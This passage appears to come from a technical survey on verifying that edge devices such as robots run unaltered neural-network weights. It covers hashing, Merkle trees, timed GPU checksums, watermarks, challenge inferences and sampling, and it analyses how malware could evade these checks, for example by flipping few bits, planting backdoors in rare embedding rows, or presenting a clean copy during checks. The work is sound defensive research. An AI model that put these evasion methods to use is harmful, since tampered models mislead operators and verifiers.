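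Direct memory access (DMA) is harder to solve because APEX voids a proof if any DMA takes place during the run, and an NPU cannot work without it. The device would have to let the NPU read the model and use its working memory while blocking every other DMA controller, and keep these permissions unchanged until the Secure World had closed the package and copied the output.

Software on the CPU cannot give the Ethos-U55 a higher security level than the software itself has. If VECODI's inference function controlled the NPU, the NPU would run as Non-Secure, and the memory gates would have to stay open to Non-Secure access. The example configuration in Nordic Semiconductor's *Corstone SSE-300 with Ethos-U55/U65 Example Subsystem for Arm Ecosystem FVP* also sets the NPU to Non-Secure. A Secure NPU could use memory that ordinary DMA channels cannot reach, but only Secure code could control the NPU.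 Part of the driver would have to move into the Secure World, and a separate filter would have to block the NPU from accessing the keys.

On larger Arm systems, *TZ-LLM* limits the NPU to the memory regions of secure jobs and runs its driver with reduced privileges, so that a flaw in the driver does not expose the rest of the TEE. *TEE-X* (2026), which runs vision models in TrustZone, instead keeps the arithmetic on the CPU because using the GPU could expose the weights. Some microcontrollers now have suitable hardware as well. The *System security* chapter of STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 manual describes configurable firewalls that stop one application from using the NPU or DMA to read another's data. For a proof of execution, the Secure World would have to control these firewalls.

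An NPU would also increase the time spent signing relative to inference. Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025), in *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, tested an Ethos-U55 with a Cortex-M55. For moderate to large networks, the NPU made inference between 7 and more than 125 times faster. At those speedups, Kiri and colleagues' inference time would fall from 1,162 milliseconds to between about 166 and 9 milliseconds. Signing at the speed Kiri and colleagues measured would take between 1.4 and 25 times as long as the inference. A newer chip would probably sign faster too, but a device that produces many results per second would still need to sign them in batches or use a message authentication code.

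## Hashing weights when the accelerator has no hash engine

When a microcontroller's CPU does all the arithmetic, the hashing code and the inference code can read the same weight bytes. An accelerator often uses a separate copy of the weights in a different format, and it usually has no circuit for computing a cryptographic hash. A verifier therefore needs to know which copy was hashed.

### From the file to the arithmetic units

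Suppose a robot's manufacturer releases its vision model as a file of 32-bit numbers, and one weight in the file is 0.7312. That weight reaches the accelerator in five stages.

1. The robot stores the file in flash or on a disk.
2. A loading program copies the file into main memory.
3. A converter rewrites the weights for the accelerator. If the accelerator works with 8-bit integers and a scale of 0.01, the converter turns 0.7312 into 73. This step is called quantization. A compiler may also reorder the weights.
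4. The driver places the result in the memory from which the accelerator reads. A desktop GPU has its own memory, while the CPU and GPU on a Jetson board share the same memory chips.
5. During inference, the accelerator fetches the 73 into a small internal memory and multiplies it by an input.

| Place | What can hash the weights there | How they can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| File in flash or on disk | CPU or hash engine | Malware rewrites the file or makes the loader open another |
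| Main memory | CPU or hash engine | Malware or a DMA transfer overwrites them |
| Converted weights | CPU or hash engine | Malware replaces them before the driver copies them |
| Accelerator's working memory | A GPU kernel, or the CPU if it has access | Another kernel, the driver or a DMA transfer overwrites them |
| Accelerator's internal memory | The accelerator's own firmware or circuits | Little opportunity, because the accelerator uses them almost at once |

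Hashing the weights early in the loading sequence is easy, but it leaves more opportunities for the bytes that inference reads to differ from the bytes that were hashed.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) presents an Intel Labs framework that aims to close the gap between checking a model and using it, but its sample loader leaves that gap open. The loader reads the model file and hashes its contents on a GPU, then passes the file's name to PyTorch, which reads the file again. Malware could replace the file between the two reads. A safer loader would read the file once and build the model from the bytes it had hashed.

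### When a published hash stops matching

Some publishers already supply reference hashes. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs a list of hashes of the weights, configuration and related files for each model in its catalogue. Customers check the signature before they deploy the model, so it authenticates the files at the first of the five stages.

Quantization changes the bytes that encode the weights. For example, the four bytes that encode 0.7312 become a single byte with the value 73. The hash of the quantized weights therefore has no visible relation to the published hash. If quantization always gives the same result, the manufacturer can run it too and publish a second hash for the quantized weights.

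TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for neural networks, makes this difficult. It turns a network into an "engine" that contains compiled GPU code as well as weights. According to Nvidia's *Engine Compatibility*, by default an engine works only on the type of device that built it, and JetPack, the software for Jetson boards, does not support the option of building engines for other types.

Two builds on the same machine may also differ. A user in the forum thread *Getting different trtmodel while compiling on the same PC* got a different file each time he converted the same model, and the files gave different, though reasonable, outputs for the same image. According to a reply in *TensorRT ICudaEngine serialization size is different for the same uff file INetworkDefinition*, this happens because the compiler chooses among several implementations of each layer, and its choice can depend on the GPU,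 the system load and the available memory. Developers can make builds more repeatable by saving these choices and reusing them, as *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?* describes.

A manufacturer can avoid the problem by building an engine for each combination of board and software version and publishing its hash, but it then has to maintain all of those files. Trusted software on the robot can instead build the engine and sign its hash together with the hash of the original file. The verifier must then trust the compiler on every robot, so the manufacturer's own build is usually the better choice. In either case, the hash should cover the whole engine, including its GPU code.

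### Hashing at load time

The host CPU can hash any model that passes through its memory. This can be slow for large models because each step of a common hash function needs the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. The model occupies about 8.6 GB, so this is roughly 330 MB per second. At the same speed, a 100 MB vision model would take 0.3 seconds. An edge board's CPU may be slower, but the delay would still be minor for a robot that loads its model once a day.

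If the accelerator has no hash engine, the CPU can hash the weights, or a hash engine elsewhere on the chip can do so without occupying the CPU. Neither method detects changes made after hashing. To prevent them, trusted software would have to copy the weights into memory that ordinary software cannot write to, hash that copy, convert it there for the accelerator, and ensure that the accelerator reads nothing else until the device unloads the model. Trusted software doesn't have this control on a board where the ordinary operating system manages the GPU's memory.

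For closed NPUs, *NPU attestation* proposes that the firmware hash the weights as it moves them into the NPU's internal memory. It would add the result to a protected register, which the computer's security chip includes in its signed reports. This would check the weights very close to where they are used, but only the chip's manufacturer can add the hashing step. A model too large for the internal memory is also loaded again on every run, so the firmware would have to hash the weights each time, or later loads might differ from the one it measured.

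### Hashing in GPU kernels

A GPU has no hash engine, but it can run a hash function as an ordinary kernel. It gets its speed from thousands of threads working at once, so a hash that processes the model from beginning to end would leave nearly all of them idle. Gan and Ghodsi use a Merkle tree, which divides the model into blocks and hashes them independently. For four blocks, the final value, called the root, is

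root = H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)),

where *h*₁ is the hash of the first block, and so on. Changing any block changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

In Sentry, each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes. GPT2-XL has about a million such blocks. A second kernel then repeatedly combines neighbouring hashes in pairs until only the root remains.

PyTorch complicates this by scattering a model's layers across GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three solutions:

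- Copying all the layers into one continuous area first is simple, but it doubles the memory that the model needs.
- Hashing each layer separately shows which layer has changed. It is slow for networks with many layers, such as ResNet152, which has 932 in their count.
- Hashing the layers in place, with a table that tells each thread where its block begins, was usually the fastest. For GPT2-XL it needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

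The in-place version ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as Sigstore, an existing signing tool that hashes on the CPU, with the largest gain for SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. With SHA-256, it ran at most about 30 times as fast in the main tests, because modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for that hash. If the 26-second CPU time was for SHA-3, the GPU took about a tenth of a second.

These tests used three data centre GPUs and an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 768 GB per second. Edge boards have much less of both. *GPU Accelerated Keccak (SHA3) Algorithm* (2019) is the closest comparison. It ran SHA-3 on a small laptop GPU, the GeForce 940MX, more than four times as fast as on the laptop's CPU for files larger than about 1 KB. A gain of that size would still be useful on a robot, but the GPU has less capacity for inference while it is hashing.

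Spoczynski and Melara wrote similar kernels for Intel GPUs, including integrated ones. They state that the time to hash a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, but give no measurements. They also point out that a GPU can't hash weights faster than it can read them from memory. For GPT2-XL on the RTX A6000, this puts the minimum hashing time at about 11 milliseconds.

Nvidia's cuPQC library now includes SHA-2, SHA-3 and Merkle trees, so developers no longer have to write all this code themselves. The manufacturer has to publish a matching reference value, because a Merkle root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same data.

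However fast the kernel is, a remote verifier can trust its result only if trusted software launches the kernel, chooses the addresses it reads and receives the root directly. Gan and Ghodsi consider attackers who alter a model before it reaches GPU memory, and they assume that the machine doing the check has not been compromised. On a compromised robot, malware could skip the kernel and report the correct root, which is not secret. It could also run the genuine kernel on a clean copy of the weights while inference used an altered one.

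The signing key needs separate protection. Sentry copies a publisher's private key into GPU memory and signs there, which takes about 9 milliseconds. That may be reasonable on the publisher's own computer, but it would be dangerous on a robot. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) point out in *SAGE* that programs on GPUs of the time were not isolated from each other's memory. The robot should send the root to the TEE and sign it there together with the verifier's nonce.

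### Timing a checksum on the GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) tests a GPU that may already be running malware. Like SWATT, the timed scheme for old microcontrollers, it uses a checksum that malware cannot forge without causing a delay. A nearby SGX enclave, which is a TEE on some Intel processors, times the checksum. A remote party first attests the enclave, and the enclave then tests the GPU.

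1. The enclave sends random challenges to the GPU and starts timing.
2. A function on the GPU uses the challenges to set the starting values of its checksums.
3. The function repeatedly reads a word of its own memory region and adds it to a checksum. The current checksum determines the next address, so the order of the reads is unpredictable.
4. Each read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. While a thread waits, the GPU carries out additions and bit shifts that also affect the checksum, which leaves no idle time for malware.
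5. The GPU adds the threads' checksums together and returns the total. The enclave computes the same total itself and checks both the value and the time.

As with SWATT, malware could hide altered code only by redirecting reads, which would take extra instructions. On an A100, a data centre GPU, the genuine function took 0.4941 seconds on average. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above that average. Adding one instruction that does nothing raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest result, 0.4966 seconds, was over the limit.

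The checksum covers SAGE's code and random filler, but not the model's weights. Once that code passes the check, it agrees on a secret key with the enclave and accepts only commands and data authenticated with that key. The enclave could then check the weights and send them to the GPU over this channel, so that the GPU would run the same weights the enclave checked.

SAGE has weaknesses even on an A100. It assumes that nobody can find a faster way to compute the checksum, which Ivanov and colleagues have not proved. They suggest adapting a method by Gligor and Woo that has such a proof. An attacker could also run altered code while computing the checksum over an intact copy. SAGE counters this with code that rewrites itself as it runs, but this version used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which left room for malware. Restoring full use made the CPU's check take 8 to 39 minutes.

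An edge board is a much worse setting:

- Boards with Arm processors have no SGX. TrustZone could host the enclave's part, but the CPU has to repeat the GPU's work. That took 21.6 seconds on a large AMD server processor and 102 seconds on an Intel one, even without self-modifying code.
- The enclave must know the GPU's exact model and clock speed. Edge boards change their clock speeds to save power or avoid overheating, and a clock only 1% faster than expected would hide the extra instruction in the A100 test.
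- The test has to occupy the whole GPU. A moving robot might be unable to see for half a second or more.
- The checksum needs hand-tuned machine code for each GPU architecture, and manufacturers publish little of the necessary documentation.

Ivanov and colleagues also limit their claim to remote attackers, since they assume software cannot alter the hardware configuration. An owner who wanted a false result could replace or modify the board.

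### A checksum from multiplications and additions

A fixed-function NPU cannot run a hash kernel at all. Gan and Ghodsi conclude that devices with specialised accelerators have to hash on the CPU. However, NPUs are very good at multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and this is enough for a linear checksum:

*S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + … + *c*ₘ*w*ₘ

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₘ are the weights and *c*₁ to *c*ₘ are coefficients that the verifier chooses. A fully connected layer already computes sums of this form, so the verifier can supply the coefficients as the layer's input. Each output is then a checksum of the weights that lead to it.

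If an attacker knows the coefficients in advance, forging the checksum is easy. Take the weights (3, −1, 4) and the coefficients (2, 5, 1):

2 × 3 + 5 × (−1) + 1 × 4 = 5

An attacker can raise the first weight by 5 and lower the second by 2:

2 × 8 + 5 × (−3) + 1 × 4 = 5

The two changes add 10 and subtract 10. In general, a set of changes δ₁ to δₘ goes unnoticed whenever *c*₁δ₁ + … + *c*ₘδₘ = 0, and anyone who knows the coefficients can find many solutions. A cryptographic hash has no such structure. Sentry offers the lattice hash as an alternative to the Merkle tree. The lattice hash also ends in addition, but it first applies a cryptographic hash to each block and its position, so an attacker cannot simply calculate which change to one block would cancel a change to another.

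Forgery is much harder if the coefficients are random and the verifier reveals them only after the weights are in place. If weight *j* has changed, then for any fixed values of the other coefficients, at most one value of *c*ⱼ makes the changes cancel. If each coefficient is a random 8-bit number, the checksum misses an alteration with probability at most 1/256. Four independent challenges reduce this bound to 1/256⁴, or about one in 4.3 billion.

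This calculation requires the NPU's exact sums, but many NPUs round each output to 8 bits before releasing it, which may erase small differences.

Malware that controls the NPU's driver can also correct the answer. If it has altered two weights, it needs to store only the two changes. With new coefficients (1, 1, 1), the altered weights in the example give 9 instead of 6. The malware computes 1 × 5 + 1 × (−2) = 3, subtracts it from 9 and reports 6. This correction is too fast for a time limit to detect.

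A linear checksum is therefore useful only if trusted software sends the coefficients to the NPU and reads the result without using the ordinary driver. If so, it tests the running copy in the format the NPU uses. It can also detect bits flipped by a hardware fault or a Rowhammer attack, where the attacker may not control the software that reports the result.

### Checking only some of the blocks

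If hashing the whole model takes too long, the verifier can ask for a few randomly chosen blocks. *AttestLLM*, the attestation system for language models on consumer devices, also relies on sampling.

Suppose a model has *n* blocks, an attacker has altered *t* of them, and the verifier checks *k*. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* blocks from *n*, and C(*n* − *t*, *k*) of these contain only intact blocks. The probability of missing every altered block is therefore

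*P* = C(*n* − *t*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If the verifier makes a new random choice in each of *r* rounds and the same blocks stay altered, the probability of missing them every time is *P*ʳ.

The table applies this to a model with 10,000 blocks, of which the verifier checks 100 (1%) in each round. With Sentry's block size, the model would be about 82 MB.

| Altered blocks | Missed in 1 round | Missed in 10 rounds | Missed in 100 rounds |
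|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 36.4% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 500 | 0.6% | Practically never | Practically never |

Sampling detects widespread changes well. If somebody replaces the whole model, a single block reveals it. A backdoor that changes 2% of the weights is also easy to find if the changes are scattered, because an 8,192-byte block holds 2,048 32-bit weights and nearly every block would contain an altered weight.

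With one altered block, the formula reduces to *P* = 1 − *k*/*n*, so the chance of detection in one round equals the share of the model that the verifier checks. Smaller blocks do not improve that chance if the verifier reads the same amount of data. Altering one block is a realistic attack, since Alsharkawy and colleagues needed only one flipped bit to ruin a language model. Even if an attacker flipped three bits in different blocks, checking 1% of the model would miss all three 97% of the time.

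Repeating rounds is an inefficient way to detect small changes. The verifier in the example needs 459 rounds to detect a single altered block with 99% probability. By then the device has hashed 4.6 times as much data as the model contains, whereas hashing everything once would have found the change with certainty. SAGE's random reads have the same problem. Ivanov and colleagues calculate that 2.5 million reads over 524,288 words leave a given word unread with a probability of 0.0085, which they call negligible. At that probability, an average run skips about 4,450 words.

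The verifier can avoid repetition by checking all the blocks in a secret random order, 100 per round, which covers the whole model in 100 rounds. However, malware that sees the requests can wait until a block has been checked and then alter it, because the verifier won't check that block again until the next cycle. The verifier can reduce this risk by choosing some blocks from the random sequence and others from the whole model, but this makes the cycle longer.

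## Testing weights with watermarks and challenge inferences

Checking 1% of a model's blocks can miss a small change many times in a row. Researchers have therefore looked for tests in which a few measurements depend on a large part of the model. A manufacturer can hide a mark in the network and have the device check for it later. A verifier can also run the network on a challenge input and compare its internal response with that of a genuine copy. Neither approach needs a hash engine, and a challenge tests the weights in the format that the accelerator uses.

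### A fingerprint in the weights

*DeepAttest* (2019), by Chen, Fu and colleagues, was an early system of this kind. It lets a device run only networks that carry the device's own fingerprint, a secret string of bits.

1. The manufacturer picks a layer and averages its weights over the output channels, which gives a shorter list of numbers, *w*.
2. It fine-tunes the network until a secret matrix *X* turns *w* into the device's fingerprint *f*.
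3. On the device, the TEE copies the marked layer into secure memory, computes *Xw* and converts the result back into bits.
4. If every bit matches the stored code, the network may run. Otherwise, the device stops it.

During fine-tuning, the manufacturer minimises

*L* = *L*₀ + γ · MSE(*f* − *Xw*),

where *L*₀ is the network's ordinary training error, MSE is the mean squared error and γ sets the weight of the fingerprint. The network thus learns the fingerprint without forgetting its task. In tests with four image networks, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

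The check runs when a network starts, when the operating system reports a change to the network's memory, and whenever a trusted timer expires. The marked layers made up 10% to 13% of each model. With one check per 100 images, latency rose by 7.2% on average on an Intel processor with a TEE. It rose by 4.4% on a GPU, which was simulated because no GPU with a TEE was available at the time.

The fingerprint does not cover the other 87% to 90% of the weights. Even in the marked layer, averaging hides some changes. Suppose an input feeds two output channels with weights 0.6 and −0.2, which average 0.2. If an attacker swaps them, the average is still 0.2. Swapping all the weights of two channels would make each compute the other's result, which could ruin the network but would leave the fingerprint intact. Chen and colleagues tested the marked layer with random noise, which does change the averages.

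They also store the weights in a secret shuffled order, so that an attacker cannot easily target particular ones. But inference runs outside the TEE and needs that order, so malware that controls the inference program could learn it. The same team warns in a 2023 retrospective, *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, that attacks on the TEE could leak the fingerprint or change the trusted timer's speed.

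### Marks in a language model's activations

Zhang and colleagues designed *AttestLLM* to keep unauthorised language models off a manufacturer's devices. It extends the idea to models with billions of weights and puts the watermarks in the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

To prepare a model, the manufacturer runs 64 sample texts through it and records each layer's input activations. It then slightly adjusts each layer's weights until a secret matrix turns the layer's output activations into a secret string of bits. The strings average 20 bits and are shorter in layers where changes would harm the model's answers more. Quantization weakens the watermarks, so the manufacturer adjusts the weights again afterwards.

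On the device, a check proceeds as follows.

1. After every 100 tokens that the model generates, a timer in the TEE triggers a check, and the TEE picks a few layers at random.
2. Ordinary software copies these layers into the TEE.
3. The TEE decrypts the recorded input activations for 16 of the sample texts, runs each copied layer on them and extracts its bits.
4. If every bit matches, the model continues. If any bit differs, the device halts the model and resets.

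The recorded activations let the TEE test layer 20 without first running layers 1 to 19. This matters because TrustZone on such devices usually provides only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory. Zhang and colleagues enlarged this memory to 512 MB with a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system and controls access to memory.

They tested six models with 1 to 15 billion weights on an eight-core Arm processor. For comparison, they also ran the models entirely inside the TEE, one segment at a time. The table gives the average increase per generated token over unprotected inference.

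| Added cost | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM, latency | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Inference inside the TEE, latency | 472.8% | 626.3% |
| AttestLLM, energy | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Inference inside the TEE, energy | 87.8% | 247.2% |

Inference inside the TEE therefore took between 5.7 and 7.3 times as long as unprotected inference. The marks raised perplexity by an average of only 0.62% for the 4-bit models and 0.07% for the 8-bit ones. However, these tests ran on a CPU. On a board where an accelerator reads its own converted copy of the weights, the TEE would have to test that copy.

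### How a small change escapes

AttestLLM saves time by sampling, so its chance of missing an altered model follows the same formula as for randomly chosen blocks. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who alters 4 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The TEE checks four layers per round. The probability that one round misses all the altered layers is

C(32, 4) / C(36, 4) = 35,960 / 58,905 ≈ 0.61.

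A conversation of 1,000 tokens includes ten rounds, and 0.61¹⁰ is about 0.007. This confirms their figure of 0.7%.

The result depends heavily on the number of altered layers. With two, the attacker escapes about 9% of the time. With one, the probability is

(32 / 36)¹⁰ ≈ 0.31,

or 31%. The TEE would need 40 rounds, or 4,000 tokens, to bring this below 1%. Zhang and colleagues assume several altered layers because their attacker searches blindly through shuffled memory. An attacker who knows where to look may need only one, since a single flipped bit can ruin a language model.

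The calculation also assumes that an altered layer always fails when the TEE checks it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four layers of Llama3-8B on other text, and all four failed. When they fine-tuned the whole model, every layer failed, but about 85% of the watermark's bits still matched. A much smaller edit may therefore leave the watermark intact, but they did not test single flipped bits.

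A matching mark is therefore good evidence that the model came from the manufacturer, but not that every weight is still the same. According to the survey *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), watermarks and fingerprints are usually used to prove ownership or identify the device that leaked a model. Resistance to small changes is useful for this, because a thief could otherwise remove the mark by retraining the model slightly.

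### Fragile marks, selective hashes and sensitive inputs

*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) distinguishes robust watermarks, which identify a model's owner, from fragile ones, which are designed to break and so reveal unexpected changes such as backdoors or compression.

*NeuNAC* (2021), by Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, is a fragile watermarking method for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. According to Alsharkawy and colleagues, it embeds the watermark in blocks of weights and can reveal both backdoors and flipped bits. They consider it unsuitable for models that generate text, because embedding the watermark reduces accuracy somewhat, which only classifiers can tolerate.

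*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that places small keyed checks inside the weights of a quantized language model. A circuit verifies these checks as the weights stream into the accelerator. On a model with half a billion weights, verification slowed weight reads by 0.41%. Across the models tested, the checks raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. The circuit has to be part of the chip, so SILK cannot protect boards already in use.

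*HASHTAG* does without a mark and hashes only the layers where a flipped bit would do the most damage. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) find these layers by multiplying each weight by its gradient, then compute an 8-bit hash of each chosen layer:

*h*ᵢ = *T*[*h*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ]

Here *x*ᵢ is the next byte of the weights, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and *T* is a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Changing one byte always changes the final hash. If an attacker changes several bytes in a layer, the hash stays the same with a probability of about 1/256. A secret byte order prevents the attacker from calculating which changes would leave the hash the same.

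In tests with six image networks, hashing one to five layers detected every targeted bit-flip attack, with no false alarms. On a Jetson TX2 board, the hashes took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds, while inference on the GPU took 59 to 241 milliseconds. Javaheripi and Koushanfar left out random flips because these rarely reduce accuracy much.

The attack in these tests was not designed to avoid the hashed layers, although the threat model allows the attacker to know which layers are hashed. Alsharkawy and colleagues point out that someone planting a backdoor could change other layers instead. HASHTAG is therefore better suited to detecting hardware faults and Rowhammer attacks than to detecting malware with full access to the weights.

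*AID* (2021) needs no access to the weights during the check. It uses "edge-points", inputs for which even a slight change to the network may change the predicted class. Four or fewer were enough to detect eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors and compression, with no false alarms. However, an attacker who learns the inputs can prepare the correct answers in advance. Keeping the inputs secret may not be enough, since Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that inputs that are more sensitive to tampering are also easier to recognise.

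### One inference with a secret seed

*TrustSeed*, by Alsharkawy and colleagues, addresses the problem of prepared answers by temporarily changing the model for each check. The verifier holds a genuine copy of the model. Each check has five steps.

1. The verifier sends a random token and a secret seed to the device's TEE over an encrypted connection.
2. The TEE uses the seed to select some of the model's weights and changes each one by a certain amount.
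3. The device runs one inference on the token with the changed model.
4. The TEE hashes the activations of the last hidden layer together with the output distribution, which lists the probability of every possible answer. It signs the hash and sends it to the verifier.
5. The verifier makes the same changes to its own copy, runs the same inference and compares the hashes. Meanwhile, the TEE uses the seed to undo the changes on the device.

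In step 2, the TEE adjusts the existing weights instead of overwriting them, because new values could erase the evidence of an attack. Suppose the correct weight is 0.5, an attacker has made it −0.5, and the seed calls for adding 0.1. The device then uses −0.4 while the verifier uses 0.6, so the attacker's change still affects the result.

To decide how many weights to change, Alsharkawy and colleagues measured how many bits of the response differed from those of the unmodified model. In the worst of 1,000 runs, changing 100 weights altered about 25% of the bits. The share levelled off at about 30% with 700 weights, compared with 50% for two unrelated responses. An attacker who knew the original response and assumed that nothing had changed would therefore guess each bit correctly about 70% of the time. If the bits were independent, the probability of guessing just 512 of them correctly would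 be 0.7⁵¹², or about 10⁻⁷⁹.

The main attraction is speed. Alsharkawy and colleagues compared TrustSeed with PReFeR, an earlier attestation scheme, which they set to hash the whole model.

| Hardware | Model | Speedup over full hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | GPT-2 Medium | 7 times |
| Jetson Orin Nano | RoBERTa | 11 times |
| Jetson AGX Orin | RoBERTa | 11.6 times |
| Jetson AGX Orin | GPT-2 XL | 30 times |
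| Desktop with an RTX 3090 GPU | RoBERTa | 41 times |
| Desktop with an RTX 3090 GPU | GPT-2 XL | 127 times |

The TrustSeed evaluation did not include a hash designed for GPUs. Gan and Ghodsi's GPU kernels achieved a similar range of speedups over hashing on a CPU. An inference, like a hash, has to read most of the model from memory. On a board where trusted software can launch a hashing kernel, TrustSeed's advantage could be much smaller than the table suggests.

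### How many flipped bits the response reveals

Alsharkawy and colleagues describe TrustSeed as "reliably detecting even single-bit alterations". It detected all the bit-flip and backdoor attacks they tried. But they chose which bits to flip based on the damage this would do, and a flip that ruins the model's answers is also likely to change its response to a challenge.

They obtained a weaker result when they flipped the most significant bit of randomly chosen weights in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, repeating each test 1,000 times. The response revealed a single flip about 70% of the time and seven flips every time. These figures are consistent, because if each flip independently has a 30% chance of going unnoticed, the probability that all seven do is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%.

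A full hash would have detected all these flips. The missed ones probably did little harm on the challenge token, but they could matter for other inputs. Flips in the least significant bits, which barely change a weight, would probably be even harder to detect.

One likely reason for the misses is that an inference on one token does not use the whole model. A language model has an embedding table, with a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and looks up only the rows for the tokens in its input. In a classifier such as RoBERTa, a change to any other row has no effect on the response. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the row for a rare trigger word, and a challenge would reveal it only if the verifier happened to choose that word. Alsharkawy and colleagues did not test such a backdoor. A challenge with many different tokens would check more rows, but hashing the embedding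 table would check all of them.

### An attacker who keeps a clean copy

Both AttestLLM and TrustSeed face an attacker who uses an altered model for ordinary work and presents a clean copy during checks.

Malware could attack AttestLLM by supplying clean layers whenever the TEE requests layers to check. Zhang and colleagues respond that the hypervisor monitors the language model's memory pages and blocks the model if anything modifies them. A timer in the TEE also stops the model if a check does not run on schedule. Zhang and colleagues report no test of either defence against this attack.

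The page monitoring also depends on the operating system, which Zhang and colleagues assume is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a reseller who can change files but cannot get past the device's boot checks. It does not hold for malware that takes over the operating system after boot, which could misreport the pages the model uses. The timer would not help, since clean layers can still arrive on time.

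TrustSeed's random seed prevents an attacker from reusing old answers, but the attacker can still produce new ones with a clean copy of the model. Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that an attacker who intercepted the changed weights and applied them to a clean copy would exceed the time limit for the response. They did not measure how long this would take, and there are at least three reasons to doubt their claim.

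- The changes are small. At four bytes for each value and four for its position, 700 changed weights come to about 5.6 KB. Finding them takes time if malware has to search the whole model, but not if it can observe where the TEE writes.
- Malware may not need to copy them at all. If it tells the TEE that the clean copy is the running model, the TEE will change that copy itself, and the check will take the normal time.
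- A complete clean copy may be unnecessary. An attacker who has flipped three bits can flip them back before the check and again afterwards.

Changes in clock speed would also make a time limit unreliable, as they would for SAGE's checksum. To rule out a clean copy of the weights, the TEE would need the same control over the accelerator's memory that it needs to hash the weights at load time.

### Why an honest device may give a different answer

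Hashing the weights involves no neural network arithmetic, so two copies of the same file always produce the same hash. TrustSeed instead hashes the results of a calculation, which can differ slightly between processors even when the weights are the same.

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

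| Order | First sum | Final sum |
|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100.4, rounded to 100 |
| 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) | 0.8 | 100.8, rounded to 101 |

A GPU divides long sums among many threads and combines the partial results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that Nvidia's libraries choose a kernel according to the GPU's architecture and the size of the calculation, and different kernels add in different orders. Tensor cores, the GPU's matrix multiplication circuits, also round differently from one generation to the next. A single device usually repeats its own results, but two different GPUs may produce different ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that using the same number format on both does not solve the problem.

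If the verifier uses a data centre GPU and the robot a Jetson board, one activation may differ in its last bit. The two hashes will then be completely different, so the verifier will reject a robot that has the correct weights. Alsharkawy and colleagues treat inference as deterministic for a given input and fixed weights, and they do not discuss differences between machines.

Undoing the temporary changes can cause a similar error. With three significant digits, adding 0.5 to a weight of 0.731 gives 1.23, and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.730. The weight has changed slightly, so later checks could fail. The TEE can avoid this by saving the original values of the 700 weights and restoring them.

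A verifier can handle rounding by accepting small differences. *TOPLOC* (2025), which verifies language model inference on remote servers, records the 128 largest activations once every 32 tokens and checks that they match within set limits. *DiFR* (2025) includes a method that compresses activations into short fingerprints with random projections. This method could distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, using only two output tokens.

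However, a comparison that tolerates rounding differences also tolerates small alterations. If an exact comparison misses 30% of random flips, a looser one will miss at least as many. The device would also have to send the activations or a fingerprint of them, because a cryptographic hash does not show how close two results are. AttestLLM has the same trade-off. Its marks consist of whole bits, which small rounding differences usually do not change, but small changes to the weights may not change them either.

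Integer arithmetic avoids part of the problem, because integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow. Many quantized networks still use fractions in some steps, such as rescaling a layer's output or computing the final probabilities, so these steps would also have to match exactly.

For an exact comparison, the safest choice is a reference board with the same processor, software and compiled model as the device. Rebuilding the model on each board could select different kernels and reintroduce the differences. The manufacturer could run the challenges on this board in advance and store the expected hashes, so the verifier would not need a GPU. Each seed would have to stay secret and be used only once. A robot that answers one challenge per hour would use 8,760 seeds a year. Storing a 32-byte seed, a 32-byte hash and a 4-byte token for each challenge would take about 600 KB.

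## Tracing execution across a CPU and a GPU

A challenge inference tests the network only during the check. The rest of the time, what a robot's GPU does depends on which kernels the CPU launches and which paths execution takes inside them. Control-flow attestation could provide evidence about both, but the designs for microcontrollers track only the CPU. In July 2026, Lindenmeier and colleagues presented WarpGuard, which they describe as the first system to attest the control flow of a CPU and a GPU together.

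### How the CPU launches a kernel

When the robot receives a camera image, its CPU hands the work to the GPU in five steps. Lindenmeier and colleagues outline the first two, and *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) describes the other three.

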